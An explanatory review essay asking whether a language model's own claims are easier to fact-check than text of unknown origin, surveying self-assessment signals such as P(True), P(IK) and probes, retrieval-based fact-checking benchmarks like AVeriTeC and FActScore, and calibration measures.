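# Is Checking a Language Model's Own Claims Easier than Fact-Checking Arbitrary Text?

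## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models are programs trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Their answers mix true and false statements in the same confident tone, and the false ones are usually called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different answers, all wrong.

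To look for such errors, a checker can treat the model's output like any other text, looking up each statement and seeing whether the evidence supports it. But unlike the writer of an arbitrary web page, the model is usually still available to examine. The checker can ask it the same question again, see how probable each word of the answer was, and read the numbers it computed while writing. One might therefore expect a language model's own claims to be easier to fact-check than arbitrary text.

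An *own claim* here is a statement that the same model both wrote and helps to check, either by judging it or by supplying signals about it. A *claim of unknown provenance* is a statement that the checker receives without its author, its prompt (the text the author was responding to) or its surrounding context. Checkers usually work on *atomic claims*, which are short statements of one fact that a reader can judge without the surrounding text.

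### What the checker has to work with

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random choice is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers on different tries. To compute the probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token.

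Someone checking a model's own claim may have fresh samples, token probabilities, hidden states and the prompt. Fresh samples show how far the model's answers agree in meaning (sampling consistency). Token probabilities include P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" or "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. Hidden states can feed a probe, a small classifier that predicts from them whether the answer is right. The prompt often determines what the statement means. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for the nearest supermarket. The model placed one on the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may be true for some Americans but was false for the researchers, who were in Oxford. Someone who knows the question and the asker's location can check the answer on a map, but nobody can check it from the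 sentence alone.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite situation, a task in which the truth score may depend only on the words of the claim, whoever or whatever wrote it. The paper excludes every method that relies on repeated sampling, since without the prompt and the full output there is nothing to sample again. The task also forbids searching for evidence, though in practice a checker who has only the claim can still do so. The checker can also run a model over a bare sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" and look at the model's internal signals, but those signals come from the model reading the sentence, not from the writing of it.

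### Two neighbouring arguments

*Truthful AI* also contains an argument that sounds a lot like the asymmetry. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. In section 4.1.3 they give reasons why this high standard might be easier to uphold for AI than for people. One is that it could be "much cheaper to evaluate compliance". Before release, a certifying body could establish that a system is robustly truthful, which nobody can do with a person. After release, someone could record everything the system says, along with the context and perhaps its internal state, so that an adjudicator can review any statement a user challenges. Software might do part or all of the judging. Recording a person this way would take constant surveillance, and even then some of the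 information might be impossible to get.

That argument compares AI speakers with human speakers, so it does not establish that a model's own claim is easier to check than an arbitrary sentence, which may itself have come from a model. Much of the effort saved comes from keeping records and automating the work. Someone still has to decide whether the statement is true. Evans and colleagues envisage a "ground truth process" for this, which may draw on human investigators, AI tools or prediction markets, and it would work in much the same way on anyone's sentence. The record still helps when checking a model's own claims, because they hold that an evaluator must read each claim in the context of the claims before it.

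People also confuse this question with whether checking is easier than producing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from next-token training generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate when used to classify statements as valid or erroneous. However, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at judging a given solution than at solving the same task. Both results can hold because the theorem uses errors drawn at random, while wrong solutions to benchmark problems may be much more plausible. Neither result compares checking a model's own text with checking text from other sources.

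### Three meanings of "easier"

"Easier" can mean that the checker makes fewer mistakes, that each check takes less work, or that more claims can be checked. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Methods of checking claims differ in how much time and compute they need. Retrieval, the fetching of outside documents as evidence, can add anything from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds per claim, according to Vazhentsev and colleagues. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a model. Their own probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, so running it takes almost no extra compute. But to get labelled examples for building the probe, they had a second model search the web for the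 names, dates and citations in the answers, so the probe still depends on outside evidence gathered in advance. Repeated sampling falls somewhere in between. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) put one well-known sampling method at five to ten times the ordinary inference budget.

Coverage depends on who is checking. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, separates black-box methods, which use only the model's output text, from white-box methods, which also use token probabilities, hidden states or the model's parameters, for example. A developer can use white-box methods on its own model, but its customers mostly can't. Hayes and colleagues note that GPT-5, Claude and Gemini expose little internal information and that recent models increasingly hide even token probabilities. Retrieval needs nothing from the writer, but it can't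 check a claim on which nobody has published evidence.

### Measuring accuracy

The most common measure of accuracy in these experiments is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a checker scores a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker gets 1. Suppose a checker gives three true claims the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false claims the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one true and one false claim, five are in the right order. The exception is the true claim at 0.4 and the false one at 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

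Whether a score of 0.9 really means 90% is therefore a separate matter, and calibration error measures it. A calibrated model, as Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, explain, is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Say a model attaches 90% confidence to ten answers and gets seven right, a gap of 20 points. It attaches 60% to ten others and gets six right, a gap of zero. The calibration error is the average of the two, 10 points or 0.10. With real data, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

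ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

where ECE stands for expected calibration error, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf_b is the average confidence there.

A checker can be well calibrated and still not be much use for finding wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues collected the confidence that language models stated in their own answers and found an AUROC of 0.610 and a calibration error of 0.299. They then fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. This reduced the calibration error to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610, so the converted percentages were about right on average but no more useful for telling wrong answers from right ones.

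The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims or answers that a checker passes as correct. Papers often call it the false positive rate. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, write it as

FPR = E[V(x, y) | y ∉ Y_x]

where V(x, y) is 1 if the verifier accepts answer y to problem x and 0 if it rejects it, and Y_x is the set of correct answers. If the checker with the five scores above accepts everything over 0.5, it lets through one of the two false claims, a false acceptance rate of 50%. A cut-off of 0.65 would bring the rate down to zero. So would rejecting everything, which is why the figure means little without the share of true claims that the checker turns away.

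Accuracy alone can completely hide this kind of failure. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a checker that passes all of them is right 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 false ones. Something similar happens when models check themselves. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, and the odds of a mistaken verdict were about 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

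### More access or special knowledge

If a model's own claims are easier to check, one possible explanation is access. The checker had the prompt, the samples or the hidden states, and any other checker with the same material would have done just as well. The other is privileged knowledge, meaning that a model's internal states hold information about its own correctness that another model cannot recover. Xiao and colleagues observe that many methods for estimating confidence assume privileged knowledge.

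Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, illustrate the difference with an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anybody in the room could have done the same. Song and colleagues say real introspection requires a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compares this with a weaker criterion from earlier work, under which a model only has to predict its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model does.

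Song and colleagues tested the idea on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Four models wrote short sentences and then said whether their temperature was high or low. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, they nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. The experiment didn't test whether claims were true, so it settles nothing about fact-checking. But a fact-checking test could use the same design, giving another model the same material and measuring whether the model that wrote a claim still judges it more accurately.

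For correctness, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, turn the distinction into a measurement. They treat a hidden state h as a combination of two parts,

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public part consists of features of the question that any model could pick up, such as its subject, and the private part consists of information specific to the one model, such as whether it retrieved the fact from memory. They train one probe on the model's own hidden states and another on a different model's hidden states for the same questions. Both probes predict whether the first model answers correctly. They call the first probe's advantage over the second the premium gap.

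Ashuach and colleagues also run the comparison on only those questions where one model is right and the other wrong. They do this because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions (about 80% of the factual ones in their tests), so a signal that predicts whether the *other* model will be right also predicts fairly well whether this one will. On the full set of questions, the gap can therefore disappear even if private information exists.

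A good many comparisons cannot separate access from privileged knowledge at all, because they change the author and the access together. Four situations are possible:

| | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| **Own text** | A model answers a question, and the checker samples it again or reads its hidden states | A model judges a bare sentence that it wrote earlier, with the question removed |
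| **Other text** | A model judges another model's answer with the question in view | A model judges a bare sentence of unknown authorship |

The everyday comparison between checking a chatbot's answer and checking a stray sentence varies both authorship and access, because the answer is the model's own text checked with access and the sentence is other text checked without it. Suppose the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.70, respectively. If access explains the whole difference, own text without access should score 0.70 and other text with access should score 0.85. If authorship explains it, those two scores should be reversed. Both explanations fit the original pair of AUROCs, so distinguishing them requires measuring the other two combinations.

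Researchers have begun to test probes on text that the probed model didn't write. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a separate "observer" model reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and a probe checks the answer from the observer's hidden states. The checker in Hayes and colleagues' work is given the question, the answer and usually the name of the model that wrote it. It reached an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' own stated confidence. This large gap doesn't rule out privileged knowledge, because the outside checker was trained on graded answers while the stated confidence had no such training, and a model may well carry information that isn't reflected in the percentage it states.

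Holding access fixed and changing only the judge gives a cleaner test. Lu and colleagues show every verifier the problem and the proposed answer, then compare models judging their own answers with models judging answers from their own family or a different one. But a stronger judge will catch more errors whoever made them, and some models' errors are harder to spot than others'. A model's own mistakes may be especially hard for it to spot, since they were plausible enough for it to write down. Experimenters can account for differences in judge strength and error difficulty by having several models judge one another's answers as well as their own, then checking whether models still do better or worse on their own. They can also keep the judge and the text the same and change only the name of the supposed author.

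## Checking claims from anywhere against outside evidence

A checker can look up a claim without knowing where it came from. Most automated fact-checking systems split the text into atomic claims, restore missing context such as names and dates, search for evidence, judge what the evidence establishes, and then give a verdict. Their accuracy is the baseline for any method that relies on a model's own signals instead.

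### One claim from start to finish

In November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that "the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) uses his claim as its example from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated.

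The sentence makes only one claim, so it doesn't need to be split. Longer texts do, and many of their sentences mean little out of context. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a language model pick out statements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Dropping these removed about 42% of the examples.

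Griffith's sentence is clearer than that, but "previous years" could mean almost any period. A checker can infer roughly when the period ends from the date of the claim, but not when it begins. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system, has a separate error category for claims like this one that omit the timeframe or the person or thing in question.

To search for evidence, AVeriTeC's annotators turned the claim into three questions. They found that total US greenhouse gas emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017, and that carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. An automated search can easily miss one of these facts or return a page about something else. In *R2VC*'s error categories, the most common retrieval failure is a passage about a different entity with a similar name.

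The wording of a search greatly affects whether it finds the evidence a checker needs. Akhtar and colleagues compare several approaches on the same 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6, searching with model-generated questions for 9, and searching with annotators' questions for 16. A long list of queries found it for 19, but the model that wrote them had already seen the annotators' questions and answers, which no checker of a new claim would have.

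The judge then weighs the evidence. Emissions fell by about 12% from 2007 to 2017, which supports Griffith, but the 2018 rise counts against him. The judge should also notice that the 2018 figure covers only carbon dioxide and rests on preliminary data. AVeriTeC's verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A system that stopped after the second question would probably have answered "supported".

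### Errors after the evidence is found

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poor searching explains wrong verdicts by following 293 claims through a system built on a small model with 9 billion parameters. The claims came from AVeriTeC, its forerunner FEVER, and FEVER 2.0, a harder version of FEVER. People wrote FEVER's claims specifically for the dataset, which uses Wikipedia as its only source of evidence.

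They first limited the system's searches to small collections made from the annotators' evidence. One search gave the judging model complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. In 34 of those errors, it answered "not enough information" when the right answer was "supported" or "refuted", and the judging model had complete evidence in 33 of the 34.

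One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but entered "supported". A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. Rules of this kind account for 18 of the 33 cases. One such rule sent claims containing reporting words such as "said" for an extra check, and it flagged "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb.

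In the other 15 cases, the model itself left the claim undecided, often because it required a more explicit statement than the annotators did. For example, given a statement that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film, it did not conclude that the film isn't horror. This is arguably reasonable, since a film can be both.

Pavlíček and colleagues also had the system search the full collections instead of small ones. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, with about 21 million Wikipedia passages to search, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC, with tens of thousands of archived web pages. On FEVER, nearly all the loss came from claims whose correct label was "not enough information". The system got 24 of 34 such claims right with the small collection but only 6 with all of Wikipedia. Wikipedia nearly always had something on the subject, and the model treated it as proof that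 the claim was true or false. Letting the system search repeatedly didn't clearly help, even when it made around ten model calls per claim instead of one. The researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so the percentages themselves may not carry over to new claims.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, attribute more of the errors to retrieval. Replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the models they tested. This gain may overstate what a perfect search engine would achieve because, as Pavlíček and colleagues point out, the annotators' answers in AVeriTeC sometimes paraphrase the fact-checker's conclusion.

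### AVeriTeC and its scores

The original AVeriTeC dataset has 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). The four possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Along with each claim, systems receive information such as its speaker and date, so its origin is partly known.

For a competition in 2025, the organisers added 1,000 claims from 2024. One annotator wrote questions, answered them from the fact-checking article and other online sources, and gave a verdict. A second annotator saw only the claim, the questions and the answers, and gave their own verdict. If the two disagreed, two more annotators tried again, and if they also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the claims on which careful people would disagree.

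To score well, a system needs both the right verdict and adequate evidence. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into a set of atomic facts, A_E, and checks how many of them the system's evidence, Ê, supports:

recall = (1 / |A_E|) × Σ I[a is supported by Ê]

where the sum runs over every fact a in A_E, and I is 1 if the fact is supported and 0 if not. The system gets credit for a correct verdict only if recall is above 0.5. Suppose the evidence on Griffith's claim came to four facts. A system that found two of them would have a recall of 0.5 and score nothing, even if it correctly answered "cherry-picking". With three, it would get full credit.

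The winning system scored 33.17%, and the organisers' baseline scored 20.23%. Teams could use only models with downloadable weights, one graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory and an average of one minute per claim. The winner did best on claims about quotations (49%) and much worse on numerical ones (17%). No team exceeded 10% on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", so Griffith's claim is in one of the hardest groups.

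*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the previous year's winner had scored 63%. The 2024 teams could use large commercial models, and the organisers later changed both the test claims and the way they scored evidence, so the drop doesn't mean fact-checking got worse.

A system can find good evidence that differs from the annotators' evidence, so 33% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the verdicts were wrong either. When people rated a sample of the evidence the 2025 systems had found, they considered about 79% of it mostly or very relevant to the claim, yet about 18% covered none of the reference evidence. The automatic evidence scores had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the human ratings of coverage.

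Scores that count only the verdict are much higher. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned Agence France-Presse's published fact-checking guidelines into instructions that a language model can consult as it works. Their best system gave the right verdict on 76.9% of 491 claims from AVeriTeC's development set, up from 73.9% for the same model without the instructions. But about 61% of the claims in that set are refuted, so a system could get that score by always answering "refuted".

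Macro F1 is less forgiving of such shortcuts. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the system is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the claims that deserve the label get it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. Chen and colleagues' most accurate system had a macro F1 of only 0.477.

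A system that does well on one collection of claims may do poorly on another. In tests by Usmanova and colleagues, the best system on expert-written scientific claims had a macro F1 of 0.70 on those claims but about 0.31 on climate claims from social media. The most accurate models on the climate claims, at around 62%, were given no evidence and had learned from training examples which label tends to go with which wording. Adding retrieved evidence reduced the accuracy of the language models tested on the climate claims.

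### What search and curated evidence add

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate how much of a checker's success comes from the evidence and how much from what the model learned in training. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale, from "true" to "pants on fire". The prompts named each claim's speaker, which could itself affect the answer.

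Without outside evidence, the standard models scored a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models scored little better. The average gain among those that improved was 0.06, and one of Google's reasoning models scored slightly lower than its standard counterpart. Web search raised the scores of OpenAI's models, by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. Google's models scored lower with search than without it, and they hardly ever cited a page.

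The largest gains came from curated evidence. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the few that best matched each claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90, and the average gain across the different kinds of model was 233%. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information, not how they reason about it.

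Their experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when a model was given six summaries per claim, the matching one was among them 98% of the time. A model could do very well by finding that summary and copying its label. Copying may also explain part of the gain from web search, since OpenAI's search models linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. Finding an existing verdict is still useful if somebody has already checked the claim, but we can learn little from these results about how well a model would weigh the raw evidence on a new one.

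*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It uses claims from the first quarter of 2026 and excludes evidence published after each claim, which rules out the later fact-check. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly sorted 89.6% of claims into acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain with search, and 62.2% without it. Search raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 81.4% to 90.5%, and that of the much older GPT-4o from 45.3% to 59.6%. Half of the claims were acceptable and half were not, so always giving one answer would score about 50%.

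These results are much better than one might expect from the AVeriTeC scores, but the tasks differ. Many of the *VeriTaS* claims come with images or videos, and misleading context counts against a claim even if its words are true. About half of the claims are corrected versions of false ones, written by language models to balance the dataset. Rothermel and colleagues found no noticeable advantage on these rewritten claims, though they accept that a system trained for the task might learn to recognise them.

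They also compared claims from before and after each model's training cutoff. Without search, the average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 on the older claims to more than 0.8 on the newer ones, with claims rated from −1 to 1. Testing on old claims therefore overstates how well a checker would do on current news, especially for methods without retrieval, which rely only on the model's memory.

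### Wrong and ambiguous labels

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. After removing statements that couldn't be checked on their own, Seo and colleagues had 1,749 examples left, each pairing a document with a statement that it did or didn't support. Four language models judged the examples. If a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three other automated checks, the researchers examined the example themselves.

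Of the 344 examples they examined, 117 (6.7% of the full set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. One dispute was about whether "United" and the "Red Devils" in a football story were the same team. A reader who knows Manchester United's nickname would say yes, but the document didn't explain it. The true number of wrong labels may well be higher, because nobody re-examined the examples where every model agreed with the existing label.

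If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker would score about 93%. The errors also affect how checkers rank. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, ranked second of nine before the labels were corrected and fifth afterward. OpenAI's much larger o1 moved from third to second. Gaps of a few points between checkers can also come from chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran their system again with identical inputs, it gave a different verdict on 20 of 293 claims.

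### The same steps on text that a model wrote

Researchers use much the same procedure to measure how often language models make things up. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits model-written biographies into atomic claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, so a biography with 15 supported claims out of 20 gets 75%. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, which extends the idea to other subjects by using Google. A language model splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it runs several rounds of searches and decides whether the results support it.

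Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for human raters.

That is a big saving over human labour, but SAFE doesn't measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer or read its hidden states, so it could check a person's essay in the same way. It does use the question and the rest of the answer to fill in missing names and decide which facts matter. It would have the same advantage with a person's reply to a known question.

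FActScore also has an unusually convenient subject, since everyone whose biography it checks has a Wikipedia page to check it against. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, chose a subject without a ready-made reference page. They had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 write 92 news stories, each containing something false. One reported a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. Another said the tennis player Aryna Sabalenka won the 2024 Australian Open final on 20 January, a week before the match took place.

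Yao and colleagues extracted 1,337 atomic claims by hand and filled in the missing people, places and dates. Both models then judged whether each claim was accurate, without the rest of the story and regardless of which model had written it. The researchers looked up the correct answers themselves.

Claims about well-known subjects were much easier to check. When GPT-4o checked its own claims without search, it failed on 39% of those from national or international stories and 80% of those from local ones. A failure could be a wrong verdict, no verdict or a right verdict for the wrong reason. GLM-4 showed a similar gap on its own claims, 42% against 74%. Both models also had more trouble with events, such as where a match took place, than with facts that rarely change, such as Sabalenka's nationality. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because national news and stable facts appear more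 often in the models' training data.

True claims were also easier to check than false ones, mainly because GPT-4o often declined to judge the false ones, but search changed this. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts on its own claims. A verdict counts as right even if the reasoning was faulty.

| GPT-4o's own claims | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without search | 87% | 2% | 11% |
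| True, with search | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| False, without search | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| False, with search | 72% | 13% | 16% |

Search raised the share of right verdicts from 50% to 71% overall, but it made GPT-4o worse at recognising true claims, and the false acceptance rate rose from 5% to 13%. Of the verdicts that GPT-4o did give, about 9% were wrong without search and 16% with it. Yao and colleagues trace 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing.

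GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims for which the search returned no results, and 64 of those verdicts were correct. Yao and colleagues think the lack of results may have prompted it to guess "false". About three-quarters of the claims were false, so that guess would usually be right here. It would work poorly for a real local newspaper, where most claims are true and many can't be found online.

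### Did machine authorship make the claims easier to check?

There is little sign in these results that machine authorship itself affects how easy claims are to check. The biographies are easy to check because their subjects are well documented, while someone checking an invented eruption may find only that no reports of it exist. A person could have written either text. Isolating the effect of machine authorship would require comparing model-written and human-written claims on the same subjects, with the same mix of true and false ones. Yao and colleagues had no human-written stories for comparison.

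Their experiment does allow a narrower test, of whether a model is better at checking claims that it wrote itself. Both judges received the same claims with the same lack of context, so access didn't vary. These are the results without search, again counting right verdicts with faulty reasoning as right:

| Author of the claim | Judge | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 50% | 5% | 45% |
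| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 41% | 2% | 57% |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 63% | 1% | 35% |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 53% | 2% | 45% |

GLM-4 got 53% right on its own claims and 41% on GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also did better on GLM-4's claims than on its own. GLM-4's claims were apparently easier for both judges, and GPT-4o was the stronger judge of both sets. Averaging over the two models cancels out these differences and gives about 52% right on both a model's own claims and the other model's. Wrong verdicts were somewhat more common on the models' own claims, at 3.5% against 1.6%.

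Two models from 2024 are not much to generalise from, and the stories could hide an advantage of checking a model's own claims because the researchers put the central errors into the prompts. GPT-4o was following instructions when it wrote that Sabalenka won on 20 January, so it may have had no uncertainty about the date to recognise later. A model that makes an error while trying to answer correctly could have been uncertain, and the checker could also include the original question when asking the model about its answer.

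## Asking a model whether its own answer is true

When the original question is available, a checker can show the model the question and the model's answer, then ask whether the answer is right. This takes one short extra call and no searching. It can work only if the model has some usable information about its own errors, and early results on this were poor. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were well calibrated. The answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

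Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results with larger models. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, used four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Nearly all their experiments used pretrained models, which had been trained to predict the next token in a large body of text but had not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

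### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues first looked at multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But this task only requires a model to weigh the options against each other. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply.

They therefore asked about one answer at a time. They gave the model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, and a proposed answer, such as George Washington, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)".

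The models then judged their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school maths problems, passages with a missing word and small programming tasks. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Selecting answers this way helped larger models more.

The probabilities were poorly calibrated at first and were usually close to 50%. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt made them reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC much less. The examples seem to have corrected the scale of the probabilities more than their order.

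Showing the model several of its own answers also helped. In one example, the question is who was the third president, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then judges "James Monroe". Its judgements improved significantly on tasks with short answers but less on maths solutions and programs, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different, so a list of them gives fewer clues. The method also takes more computation, since the model has to write five answers instead of one.

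### P(IK)

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. There is no claim to check at that point, but a checker can take a low P(IK) as a sign that the model's answer will need outside evidence.

Unlike P(True), P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, requires training. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label from the question alone.

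The table shows how well the largest model's P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. One version was trained only on trivia, and the other on every task except the school maths problems.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |
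| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over very well to arithmetic, but on missing-word questions the model did only slightly better than guessing. Calibration often carried over badly. The model gave low scores to almost everything on the missing-word questions, so a 50% cut-off chosen on trivia would have been useless there.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Putting the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised this to 78%, although the training questions did not include articles.

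A high AUROC for P(IK) might only mean that the model has learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues recognised this problem, compared two models, and found that only a small part of the signal was specific to each.

### Why later training can damage calibration

Companies turn pretrained models into chatbots with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, and the training raises the probability of the kinds of answer that people prefer. This can push the model's probabilities toward certainty.

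Suppose that on a certain kind of question, A is the right answer 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model gives A a probability of q. Pretraining penalises the model according to how improbable it considered the actual next token. If the text always contains the right answer, the average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = 0.7. Now suppose that the training instead gives one point for each right answer. The average reward is

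0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest when q = 1. The model does best by always answering A, and its probabilities no longer reflect the 30% chance that A is wrong.

RLHF versions of the 2022 models looked badly miscalibrated. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. In a choice between two options, it turns 97% into about 80%. This doesn't change the order of the P(True) scores, so RLHF had apparently distorted their scale but kept the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't repair.

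### Confidence stated in words

Many companies don't show customers their models' token probabilities. An outside checker can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is itself generated text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required picturing a physical scene or doing a long calculation. Others asked for an exact word from a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers used the Brier score,

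B = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where n is the number of questions, p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Someone who guessed among the four options and honestly stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105).

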